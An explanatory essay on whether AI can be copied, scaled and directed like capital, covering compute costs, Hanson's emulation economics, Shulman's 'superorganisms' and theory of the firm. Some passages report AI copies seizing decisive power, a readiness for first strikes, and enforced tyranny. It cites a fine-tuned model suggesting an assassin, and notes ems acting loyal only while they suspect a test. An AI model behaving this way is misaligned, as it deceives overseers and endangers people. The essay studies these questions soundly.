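# Could AI Systems Be Copied, Scaled and Directed Like Capital, and Would the Winner Take All?

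## What copying, scaling and directing an AI would mean

Economists divide the inputs to production into labour, which is human work, and capital, which is everything else, such as machines, buildings, chips and software. "Capital" also means the money that buys those things. A company with cash can order a second machine identical to the first and switch it on, but it cannot order a copy of its best engineer, who may also resign, hold out for more money, disagree with the plan or die.

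Owners can buy and accumulate artificial intelligence like machinery, but it does skilled work that employers have always paid people to do, so the economist Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, classes it as both capital and "synthetic labor". Some writers conclude that whoever has the most money could buy chips, use them to do skilled work, and spend the proceeds on more chips until nobody else could catch up. Critics reply that chips are expensive, that large numbers of copies are hard to coordinate, and that know-how leaks to competitors. These arguments rest on several separate claims, some much better supported than others.

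### What a copy costs

For economic purposes, a model is a large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections inside a neural network. In training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a job. Both training and inference use computing capacity, or compute, which means the chips and the running of them. A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model, and many copies can run at once from the same weights.

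Copying a trained model's file costs almost nothing, but developing a model worth copying is expensive. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs behind released models. The rest went on experiments, generating synthetic data and other research. They found the same pattern at two far smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 23% (MiniMax) and 12% (Z.ai) of the research compute budget.

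The developer pays this bill once, so it can spread the cost over every copy it runs. If *F* is the cost of developing a model, *N* the number of copies and *c* the cost of running each one, the average cost of a copy is *F*/*N* + *c*. If *F* is $5 billion, the development cost per copy is $5 million with a thousand copies and $5,000 with a million. Spreading the development cost does not reduce *c*. Every working copy occupies chips that could be used for something else.

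Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, write that advanced AI would turn scarce talent into an input with a high fixed cost and a "very low (or zero)" marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Current costs are far from zero. Epoch AI, a research group working from press reports of near-final figures, put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference (running the models), against revenue of $4.5 billion. Inference therefore cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue.

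The cost of running AI at any fixed level of skill is falling very fast, though. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that it has fallen roughly 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that developers cannot spread inference costs as they spread training costs, but that the burden may not last if the price of a given capability keeps dropping. Total spending has nevertheless risen. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Spending can rise even as last year's skill gets cheaper, because newer models and growing use require more chips. The falling price also gives the leader no special advantage,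 since it lowers *c* for its competitors too.

### Three properties that can come apart

Saying that AI is "like capital" conflates the claims that it can be copied, that it can be scaled and that it can be directed.

Copying means that a second instance has exactly the skills of the first. People cannot pass on skill this way, largely because so much of it is tacit, meaning that the expert cannot put it into words. Chatterji and colleagues retell a case from the Japanese manufacturer Matsushita, whose engineers set out in 1985 to build a home bread machine and could not get the dough to bake evenly. Comparing X-rays of their loaves with X-rays of a baker's loaves did not show them what to change. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, spent months as an apprentice to the head baker of an Osaka hotel, and then a year with the engineers, before the machine could imitate the way the baker stretched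 and twisted the dough. A trained model also has skills that nobody can spell out, but they are stored in its weights, so transferring the file to another machine copies them, along with the model's flaws. What a copy learns during a job does not enter the weights unless the developer trains it in, so two identical copies may know different things after a few hours of separate work.

Scaling means that spending more money promptly gets more work done, which often isn't true when the money is spent on people. The essayist L Rudolf L, in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, gives the example of Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX, had much better funding for most of its history and employs almost as many people, but has been soundly beaten by it. L Rudolf L argues that talent is rare, that buyers without talent of their own struggle to recognise it, and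 that the best people tend to care about things other than pay. Software that anyone can copy would remove most of this difficulty. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, includes the argument that by the time developers can create one mind on a computer, they will have enough compute to run many, partly by reusing the chips that did the training. But more work does not always bring faster results. Extra copies of an AI biologist, for example, would not make cells divide faster. Chatterji and colleagues adopt a list from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of limits on progress that extra intelligence does not remove by itself, including physical laws, missing data and the pace of the outside world.

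Directing means that the AI does what its owner wants. Economists call the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your aims rather than their own the principal-agent problem. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a company staffed by copies in which this problem disappears from the workforce. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, doubt that ownership solves it. No contract covers every case, and no developer can fully specify what it is rewarding during training, so even if AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". One of their examples is a model that researchers fine-tuned only to write insecure code, which then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. I don't think such cases prove that AI workers are harder to manage than people, who also behave in ways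 their employers don't expect.

Someone who owns a model's file may still not control how the model behaves. A company that rents a model from its developer can direct it only as far as the developer's safety training and terms of use allow.

### Exit, politics and death

Human staff hold back an owner's plans in three ways that machinery does not: exit, politics and death. Workers exit when they quit, taking with them knowledge that the employer paid to build up. Politics is everything they do to get their way while they stay, including bargaining, refusing orders, organising and quietly pursuing their own aims. Death, along with retirement and decline, removes skill and leadership that the organisation must then rebuild in somebody new. Exit and politics are based on a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. As Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* summarises it, people who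 are unhappy with a group can leave ("exit") or speak up and try to change it ("voice"). Hirschman wrote mainly about customers and members of organisations such as clubs, and *Hirschman and Voice* points out that later scholars applied the terms to employees. Politics as used here is broader than voice, and death is an addition to Hirschman's scheme.

An AI's weights do not age or resign, and their owner can keep backups, which removes the problems of death and ordinary exit. But the knowledge can still leave through theft. A departing engineer takes only what one person can remember, whereas a thief who copies the weights gets the whole skill, and the company may not notice because it still has its own copy. Politics is the least settled of the three problems, because whether it disappears depends entirely on whether owners can really direct the AI they own.

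### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the case for a runaway winner looks like this:

1. AI can do the work that now requires skilled people.
2. Extra copies are cheap compared with the people they replace.
3. Owners can direct the copies.
4. What the copies produce pays for more copies.
5. The resulting lead compounds faster than rivals can copy it.

If all five hold, the contest is winner-takes-all, meaning a small early lead grows until one party has nearly everything. Writers on the subject mostly assume the opening claim and ask what would follow. Chatterji and colleagues explicitly set aside how likely it is, and L Rudolf L stipulates an AI that does most paid work better or more cheaply than people.

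The objection about compute costs applies to cheap copying (2) and reinvestment (4). A large enough buyer may push up the price of chips and electricity, so that each round of copies costs more than the last. Coordination problems affect direction (3), and also ability (1) when the work needs a team rather than one person. A thousand obedient copies can still duplicate each other's work or all make the same mistake.

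Diffusion, the spread of a technology or its gains beyond those who developed it, is the objection to the final step (5). One route is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, but note that the method cannot by itself produce a model better than the best existing ones. Denain and Wu's breakdown suggests another route. If most of the cost of a model is finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer can avoid much of that cost. Such a rival should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

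The final step matters a good deal, because the other four describe growth that anyone with money can achieve. Suppose a leader has twice as many copies as its follower. If both stocks double every year, then after ten years the leader still has twice as many, or two thirds of the total. If the leader's stock triples each year while the follower's doubles, then after five years the ratio is about 15 to 1 and the leader has 94% of the total. So to win, the leader has to keep growing faster than the others or find some way to stop them.

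### Who the winner might be

The most modest version of the claim concerns one firm in one market. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) compares AI agents (models that use tools to work on a task over many steps) to ordinary software, where low replication costs have tended to leave a few companies dominant. Carmakers and furniture makers have less scope for monopoly because their products are costly to replicate. One company absorbing the whole economy is a far larger claim. Patel did not think it inevitable, and was only "25% sure" of the essay's general picture.

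For a country, the usual standard is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a lead is large enough depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not do so now, and dominating rivals may be much harder than threatening to destroy them. A country could therefore become by far the richest in the world without being able to dominate it.

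A small ruling group needs the soldiers, officials and workers it depends on to become replaceable, but it does not need a lead over foreigners. L Rudolf L expects control over AI armies to be more centralised, which would make a coup easier, but also expects permissions to be written into code, which could make a coup harder, and leaves the net effect open.

Owners of capital as a class could also gain at the expense of wage earners, even while competing fiercely with one another. L Rudolf L's point about cloning supports this outcome better than it supports a single winner, since the cloned star researcher would be available to everyone who can afford the chips. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) allows that national income could shift from labour to capital, but also that concentration could fall if cheap, widely available agents let startups run operations that used to need a large staff. Mixed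 outcomes are possible too. Chatterji and colleagues describe a few AI suppliers raising costs and squeezing margins for the many firms that depend on them, which would combine concentration among suppliers with competition among their customers.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Thought experiments about copied minds can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and they sometimes reveal an unstated assumption. They do not show how likely the assumptions are to be true. Economic models do the same with equations, and are most useful for identifying the quantity the outcome depends on, such as how easily machines can replace people. Researchers have to estimate that quantity from data, and there is no data yet from an economy in which AI does most of the work.

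Political writers draw on strikes, mutinies and rulers who needed their subjects' cooperation. These cases can show that needing other people's cooperation once constrained the powerful, but not that removing this constraint would hand everything to one of them. Estimates of how many AI copies the available chips could run put limits on the argument, though they vary greatly with the amount of compute assumed for a day's skilled work. Experiments on teams of agents measure coordination directly, but only for particular models and on tasks that researchers can score. Industry records can show whether leading companies pull away from their rivals, but they cover only a few years, during which people still ran the companies. A gap that stayed narrow over that period is good evidence that leads have not compounded so far, and weaker evidence about a time when AI copies do most of the work.

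## Thought experiments: populations of copied minds

People were arguing about copyable workers long before there were trained models worth copying. The early arguments concern whole brain emulation, in which scientists would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to build software that behaves as that person would. Nobody has done this, but it is a convenient thought experiment because an emulation has human skills and motives, which economists already have theories about. Most of what is new in the scenario therefore comes from copying.

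In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson supposed that scientists would learn to model small parts of the brain before they could design an intelligent program from scratch. They could then move a mind onto a computer without understanding how it works as a whole, much as a programmer can port software to a new machine without redesigning it.

### Why wages fall to the cost of the hardware

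Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. An investor offers to lend the money for a second copy of her. The copy would start with her skills but none of her possessions, and it would owe money for its own hardware. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to repay the loan and still have a life worth living. Each new copy can then consider the same offer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an emulated lawyer earns $60 an hour and her hardware rents for $10. A new copy earns $50 an hour more than it costs to run, so lenders are keen to pay for another. But each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, and their hourly wage falls to $40, then $20. Copying stops when the wage reaches *r* + *m*, where *r* is the hardware rent and *m* is the least a copy will accept on top of it. A lawyer who wants at least $5 an hour beyond her hardware rent will keep agreeing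 to copies until the wage reaches $15.

Most emulations might refuse to live like that, but this would make little difference, because copies of a few willing ones could fill the whole market, provided there were too many of them to collude to keep wages up. Hanson expected a large fraction of all contract lawyers to be copies of the one who would work for the least. If somebody equally good will accept $2 above her rent, the wage falls to $12. Investors would also look for capable people with "extreme and pliable values", since such people would be the most likely to repay them.

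The rent can change too. A rush to make copies raises the price of hardware, so at first the wage may fall only until it equals the higher rent, somewhere between $10 and $60. Once factories have built more machines, the rent drops back towards the cost of making and powering them, and the wage falls with it.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) expanded the scenario into a book about a society of emulations, or "ems". By the time scans of 1,000 people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages have fallen to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. A passage that Econlib reprints calls this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Industrial economies escaped because output grew faster than population. But emulations have no childhood,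 and their numbers can grow as fast as factories can build computers.

### Who gains from cheap copies

In this scenario, each worker becomes poorer while the economy becomes richer. The gains go to people who own the hardware, lend the money for copies or hold shares in businesses that use the cheap labour. Hanson argued in 1994 that someone with diverse investments could stop working and still get steadily richer, while someone whose only asset was the ability to work would lose badly. He advised people to diversify, and governments to tax copying and compensate the losers rather than ban copying.

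The people who are scanned can also gain if there are few of them. If scanning a brain costs far more than copying the result, the first few people scanned have a head start in experience and reputation, and billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill nearly every job. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. A clan that has paid for long training might also limit how many copies it makes, so that it can charge more than their running cost and recover the investment.

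A clan that limits its numbers is behaving like a monopolist, which the wage argument rules out. Wages fall to the cost of hardware because nobody can stop a competitor from making another copy. A sole owner of all emulated lawyers would stop copying much earlier, since each extra copy lowers the price of the others. The subsistence wage therefore depends on competition, and it gives no reason to expect a single winner. For one group to win, it would need an advantage that the others cannot buy along with the hardware.

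### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman proposed such an advantage in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He was then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Most of the group's advantages come from being able to delete members without resistance.

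The simplest advantage is that emulations could avoid working while tired. People work much worse when they are tired, distracted or bored, and not at all when asleep. An emulation's owner could save its state regularly, find the moment when it was working best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task, deleting the copy afterward. For longer work, the owner could have one copy read the background material, save its state again, and start a new copy from that state for each part of the job. Shulman guessed that this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

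Better training might matter more, because its gains accumulate. A superorganism could put thousands or millions of copies of one person through different courses of study, test them all, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest. It could also try software changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery, though most of these changes would do damage. Some discoveries would work on anybody, but others would work only on the person they were tried on. The more discoveries were specific to one person, the harder it would be for an outsider to catch up by imitation.

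The same methods could produce workers the group can trust. Copies start with the motives of the saved version, so examiners could test some of them psychologically and in staged situations, inspect their software, and then rely on untested duplicates. Because experience might still change a copy's values, members would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had changed much, and fresh copies from the same file would replace them.

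Ordinary people would presumably try to escape deletion, but Shulman argues that some people already hold views on which it isn't so bad. He cites a survey about the philosopher Derek Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys the traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. Someone who cared more about a cause than about personal survival could also accept deletion, as some soldiers accept death. A few such people would be enough, because they would be copied most.

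### Hanson's reply

*Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's response on his blog, accepts that copies could share values but disputes how much this would help. To Hanson, Shulman's argument seemed to treat values as a small file that a large mind can store anywhere using almost no resources. But nobody knows whether values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind, and if the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too. Finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Even perfectly matched values are "consistent with quite poor coordination", since other things, which Hanson did not list, also affect whether a group acts together. For instance, two identical copies in different offices could want exactly the same outcome and still order the same part twice.

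Deleting copies and starting again from a single template keeps the group loyal but loses what the copies have learned. Suppose one copy spends a year on tax law and another on shipping contracts. There may be no way to merge them into one mind with both skills, so the group must either discard what they learned or use the copy that is best on average as the new template, which may be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thought innovation would suffer greatly. In 1994 he had already suggested that a large family of copies might think too much alike to do well in creative trades, though their similarity could help the family build a reputation in a field like contract law.

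Hanson had a similar worry about breeding for loyalty. Genes and culture have been adapting people to work in loyal teams for a very long time, so if humans still aren't more devoted, greater devotion probably weakens something else, such as mental agility. This argument is suggestive at best, because evolution selected for survival and reproduction under ancient conditions, and an employer might gladly accept a tradeoff that would have been ruinous for a forager.

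Hanson's best point is probably that most of the gains do not require a superorganism. An emulation could agree before copying that the new copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Contracts, property rights and trade would then provide most of the gains that Shulman attributed to self-sacrifice. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a family of copies would cost little more. *The Age of Em* includes Shulman's short-lived workers on this basis. It calls them "spurs", has them do most of the work, and estimates the saving at a factor of two or three. In the book, most emulations regard the end of a spur as something they will not remember, rather than as a death.

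Contracts are a weaker answer to the argument about training. A clan that experiments on a million copies of itself still learns things that do not work on other people, whether its members are devoted or under contract. Hanson partly granted this in a note he later added to his reply. He expected that some range of jobs would have an efficient scale of training, at which all the workers would be copies of one intensely trained em. Those workers would coordinate "a bit better" because they would find it easier to agree on values. He saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales, and thought organisations of ems would be at most somewhat larger than ours.

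### From the market to a world order

In Shulman's account, emulations earn a subsistence wage, just enough to rent the hardware they run on. A group that is even slightly more productive can pay a little more for hardware, and emulations who live on wages can then no longer afford to run. Superorganisms "of one sort or another" would come to make up most of the population. This leaves open how many there would be, so they may still compete bitterly with one another after this type of organisation has won.

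A superorganism could also earn more from an improvement than an ordinary clan could. If an improved emulation copied itself freely, wages would fall and the inventor would capture little of the benefit. Its members, with stable shared values, could avoid excess copying without patents or police, and spend the profit on further experiments.

A government might ban superorganisms, but if economies double every few weeks, a country that allowed them could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries would have to drop their bans or risk domination. Shulman adds that a country with superorganisms might be much more willing to fight. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where whichever strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. People who care about their own survival would face a 90% chance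 of death if they attacked, but for a superorganism the losses would resemble the deletion and replacement that happen every day. The survivors could then use the spoils to rebuild the population.

A population cut to a tenth needs a little over three doublings to recover, or about ten weeks at three weeks per doubling. But the example includes only two powers. If a third country of equal size stayed out of the war, the attacker would emerge a tenth as large as that country and remain so for as long as both grew at the same rate. The attacker would also have lost computers and factories, and it is unclear how much it could take from an enemy it had completely destroyed. *The Age of Em* makes the related point that ems need not fear death but would fear the destruction of war. In 1994, Hanson saw "no clear military implications" beyond cheaper soldiers and the danger of sudden change, since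 copying gives little indication of whether attack is cheaper than defence.

A government could also rule its own country through copies of the tested and trusted file. Shulman describes billions of copies with the same views staffing an army, bureaucracy and police force, and being replaced regularly to keep their views from drifting. There could be one such official for every other resident. They might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

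Finally, several such states could form one world order. Two governments that distrust each other could set up joint inspection teams containing copies from both sides. Each inspector could raise a public alarm. To keep either side from using the teams to spy, messages would be too short to hide codes in, and the teams would be reset regularly to saved versions. If enough states joined, the result would be a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory.

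A singleton need not have a winner, since a democratic world republic would count, and so might a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. Bostrom (1998) had already said in a mailing-list message, *Singleton and programming*, that the idea does not imply a unity of mind. He thought life from Earth would more likely than not eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have kept getting larger, from bands to states to international organisations. The routes he lists include one country's decisive technological lead and also agreement, which is the route Shulman's inspection teams fit. In the part of Shulman's paper that ends in a single world order, superorganisms that had failed to defeat one another, or had not tried, create that order by treaty.

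Hanson objects to the whole sequence on the grounds that larger groups are harder to unify. The parts of one animal's brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and a firm's staff more closely than a nation's citizens. Nations throughout history could have gained a lot from cooperation, but they did not achieve that kind of unity. This is decent evidence that unity gets harder with size when the members are different people. It is weaker evidence about copies, because copies have never existed and Shulman's methods target the differences that make large groups of people hard to unite.

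### From emulations to trained models

*The Age of Em* assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Instead, trained models already do much skilled work, while brain emulation remains hypothetical. Shulman has since applied the same reasoning to trained AI. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes a world in which a cent's worth of electricity does work that now costs hundreds of dollars, leading to a rush to make chips.

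The wage argument applies to trained models almost unchanged. A trained model does not have to agree to being copied, so the extra payment *m* disappears and competition pushes the price of its work towards the cost of compute. Anthropic spends 60 cents on inference per dollar of revenue, according to Epoch AI, so its prices are about 1.7 times the running cost, not counting training costs. This comparison is rough and comes from a market in which people still do most jobs, but the ratio is within Hanson's factor of four.

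Owning the worker matters less for profits than one might expect. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that, without legal or moral barriers, self-interest would lead the creators of ems to keep them as slaves. *The Age of Em* argues that low wages leave little profit in slavery. In the invented example, an owner who paid the lawyer nothing would save $2 an hour. In an earlier Econlib post (2016), Caplan objected that employers would copy the most docile and "robot-like" people they could find, which would make most of the book's detail about em society wrong. According to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson did not think docility mattered much for most of the book. But docility matters a good deal for who holds power, and trained models are closer to Caplan's picture than to Hanson's in this respect, because developers try to train the character they want instead of searching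 for a person who has it.

The advantages Shulman described for superorganisms also apply to AI models, but some of them give no developer an edge over its rivals. Every session of any developer's model starts from the same weights, without fatigue, and ends without the evolved fear of death that makes a human emulation want to escape. In Shulman's argument, superorganisms win because they compete with emulations who want to live, so a company whose model lacks that wish gains nothing over a competitor whose model lacks it too. Training experiments can give a developer a lead, because it can learn things its rivals don't know. How long that lead lasts depends on whether the lessons work on other models, as Shulman recognized.

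Loyalty is less certain. An owner who tests one copy learns something about all the others, but any fault the test misses is in all of them too. *The Age of Em* describes employers testing ems in simulations that the ems cannot tell from reality, and predicts that ems will behave especially loyally in strange situations because they will suspect a test. That suspicion keeps them behaving loyally only while it lasts, and it makes the test results harder to interpret. A model has no human childhood and no family to be loyal to, but training may give it dispositions that nobody intended.

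Hanson's point about specialists is weaker for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do) than for emulations. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that emulations must choose between shared values and efficiency, because different people are best at different tasks. Copies of one AGI could each specialise and probably keep the same values, so a superorganism made of them could grow larger. A developer can also train one model on the records of many jobs, which is much closer to merging experienced workers than anything Hanson allowed for emulations. But specialising may also change the copies' values, as Hadfield and Koh's example of the insecure-code model shows.

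Dai wrote that he had asked Hanson what besides values makes coordination hard, and had received no answer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested an answer in the comments on Dai's post. Shah had struggled in large companies because the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand easily, not because he wanted something different from his employer. Explaining such a plan could take a lot of effort even if the workers were perfectly loyal. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims are the larger problem in companies. Experiments with teams of AI agents can measure some of these coordination problems directly.

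Hanson's contracts would also need some adjustment for AI models. They work on an emulation because it wants to live and has money to lose. A model with no such interests would have no reason to bargain, so the companies that own the models would contract with each other instead. Each company would still have to control its own copies through training and supervision.

### How large are the effects?

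These arguments show the direction of a pressure much better than its strength. A reviewer on the Bayesian Investor blog, in a 2016 post also called *The Age of Em*, asked whether em wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence. Hanson's factor of four allows for either, and also for a worker who earns four times the hardware cost and can save most of those earnings.

Hanson and Caplan disagree far more about growth, even though both were reasoning about the same imaginary technology. Hanson chose an economic doubling time of one month for the book, based partly on how quickly machines might reproduce themselves and partly on the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Caplan expected zoning, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to limit growth, and said he would be amazed if ems doubled the world's annual growth rate. If growth is about 3% a year, the economy would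 double about every twelve years at twice that rate.

Small guessed probabilities can also compound into large ones. Caplan noted that if ems live through millennia in one human year, even a 0.5% chance per em generation that they seize human property comes to about 40% a year. This figure assumes roughly 100 generations in the year. If he had guessed 0.05%, the result would have been about 5%.

Shulman's step from productivity to dominance is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If superorganisms begin as 1% of all emulations and their numbers grow 10% faster each month than everyone else's, they reach half the population in about four years. With an edge of 1% a month, it takes more than 38 years, and if the lost innovation outweighs the gains from loyalty, their share shrinks. The monthly edge depends on both Shulman's severalfold gain on short tasks and Hanson's loss of mental agility,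 and neither Shulman nor Hanson could measure their net effect.

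## Theory of the firm: would one automated company absorb the rest?

Shulman and Hanson disagreed about how large a group of copies could grow before it became too hard to run. Economists have had a theory of this limit for ordinary companies since Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), which tried to explain why companies exist. Textbooks described an economy coordinated by prices, with no one in charge. But inside a company, a worker changes departments because a manager orders it, not because the new department pays more. If prices coordinate work so well, it is puzzling that companies use managers.

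Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, and sign a separate contract for each job. For work that stretches over months, the buyer often can't say in advance what the job will involve. Employment replaces all of this with one contract, in which the worker agrees to follow orders within certain limits.

That raises the opposite question of why one big firm doesn't produce everything. Coase thought that each extra activity eventually becomes more expensive to organise, and that an overstretched manager starts putting people and machines to the wrong uses. A large firm may also have to pay more for what it needs, for example because some people would rather run a small business than a department. Organising gets harder as a firm's activities become more spread out and more varied. So a firm grows until organising one more transaction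 internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

Copying weakens each of these limits. An AI manager may have no wish to run its own business, and a company that needs more management can start another copy of its best manager. But the cost of using the market can fall too. Coase pointed out in a footnote that most inventions change both this cost and the cost of organizing work inside a firm, and that the telephone would shrink firms if it reduced the cost of using the market more. Suppose, to use invented figures, that reviewing a contract costs a company $100 in-house or $120 through an outside firm, including the cost of finding and instructing that firm. The company keeps its own lawyers. If AI cuts the in-house cost to $50 and the outside cost to $40, the company closes its legal department, even though in-house review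 now costs half as much as before.

### Patel's automated firm

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* is mostly about the internal side of that comparison. Patel, who had only 25% confidence in the essay, assumes that AI can do basically anything a person can and asks what a company would gain from having digital workers.

The most obvious gain is from copying. Google could run a million AI software engineers with the skill and judgment of Jeff Dean, one of its best-known engineers. It could also copy a team whose members already work well together, such as the early staff of SpaceX, and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copying management might matter even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers and apply the same strategy everywhere. This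 would remove much of Coase's limit on management.

Patel then supposes that a central "mega-Sundar" could absorb what all the copies learn, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights. Hanson doubted that emulations could merge their experience like this. If mega-Sundar couldn't merge the copies' experience, it would have to rely on reports from subordinates, as human executives do, though it could read far more of them.

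If another good engineer costs only the compute to run one, companies will spend the most on jobs where extra thinking improves the result. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running its AI chief executive, which could simulate how regulators and competitors would react over several years before it buys another company. Size is an advantage here because a decision that raises profits by 1% is worth $10 million to a company earning $1 billion and $1 billion to one earning $100 billion, so the larger company can afford to spend a hundred times as much on it. How much the extra spending helps depends on whether more compute keeps improving the decision. If most of the benefit comes from the first million dollars' worth, the smaller company will decide nearly as well.

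For narrower jobs, the company would distil smaller specialist models from its central model. Patel expects them to differ in skills more than in facts, because facts take up little room in a model and complex skills probably take up a lot. An AI that runs a data centre could be trained to understand every component deeply, and the company could spread the cost of that training over all the copies.

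Finally, a successful company could reproduce itself. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks why exceptional corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Gwern answers that they "cannot replicate themselves" because they are made of people, who can't be copied. Many cannot even stay the same as they age, and they lose their early efficiency. An earlier essay, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Competition for limited resources does not produce evolution unless offspring closely resemble their parents, and much of a corporation's character comes from its key officers, who cannot divide as cells do.

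An AI company's officers could be copied. Patel imagines 100 copies of an AI Elon Musk, each with $100 million to start a company in a different industry. The best of them could then become templates for the next round. But selection also requires the copies to differ, so the owner would have to vary them on purpose and accept that many would fail, at a cost of $10 billion a round. Copying the staff also wouldn't reproduce some of the reasons the original company succeeded, such as its customers, its licences, or having entered the market first.

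### Profit and loss as an outside test

A company that can copy an AI system to do any task has little reason to pay another firm's markup. Patel therefore asks whether the first company to automate everything would take over the whole economy, and again uses Gwern's work to explain why it might not.

Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* starts from a common defence of free markets, that nobody can solve the problem of planning a whole economy. Companies complicate this defence because they plan internally, and better computers and data let planners solve ever larger problems. As Patel presents Gwern's argument, a planner still needs an external measure of success. Training a model requires a "loss function", a number that shows how wrong the model is, and profit and loss serve the same purpose for a company. Internal planning may work better than the market for a while,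 but the plan can drift from what customers will pay for.

An AI that ran steelworks, car factories and dealerships could check whether its own steel was too expensive as long as other companies still sold steel. Once it owned every steelworks, head office would set the price its factories paid for steel, and a wasteful steelworks could look profitable.

This is a good argument against one company planning everything, but it doesn't rule out companies much larger than today's. A company with a third of every industry could still learn from outside prices. Patel also suggests that a company might make its departments compete for capital and compute. One owner could then control much of the economy without planning it centrally. But the owner would not face the competition its departments do, since no competitor could take its customers if it chose badly. Patel expects the balance to shift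 towards larger firms as they get better at copying whatever works.

Even if the principal-agent problem disappears among the staff, Patel expects it to get worse between shareholders and AI managers, because the managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders know "roughly nothing". Shareholders can partly make up for this by comparing a company with its competitors, which would be impossible if it had absorbed them all.

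Patel expects data and intellectual property to become the main barrier to rivals. General Motors could run AI copies as skilled as Tesla's engineers, but it could not get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving data behind it without stealing them. This barrier protects a leader much less outside its own industry, since driving data is not much use for designing medicines. It may also not last. Chatterji and colleagues ask how long AI would take to uncover competitors' valuable intellectual property.

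### Hayek and the manager on the spot

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather all the knowledge needed to run an economy well, because much of it is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. A shopkeeper may know of surplus stock that could cover a shortage, or of a lorry about to return half empty. Such information might be useless by the time it reached a planning office, so Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

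In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this case. Their basic model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The managers decide how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and everyone then bargains over the proceeds. Managers who own their cafés can fall back on them if bargaining fails, so they have more reason to make the effort. A headquarters that owns both cafés can coordinate them, which makes the managers' effort more valuable.

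Let *λ* be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return to a manager's effort, and let *α* be the fraction of the uncoordinated return that a manager could get without headquarters. Under the model's bargaining rule, the fallback has three times the weight of the coordination gain, so central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

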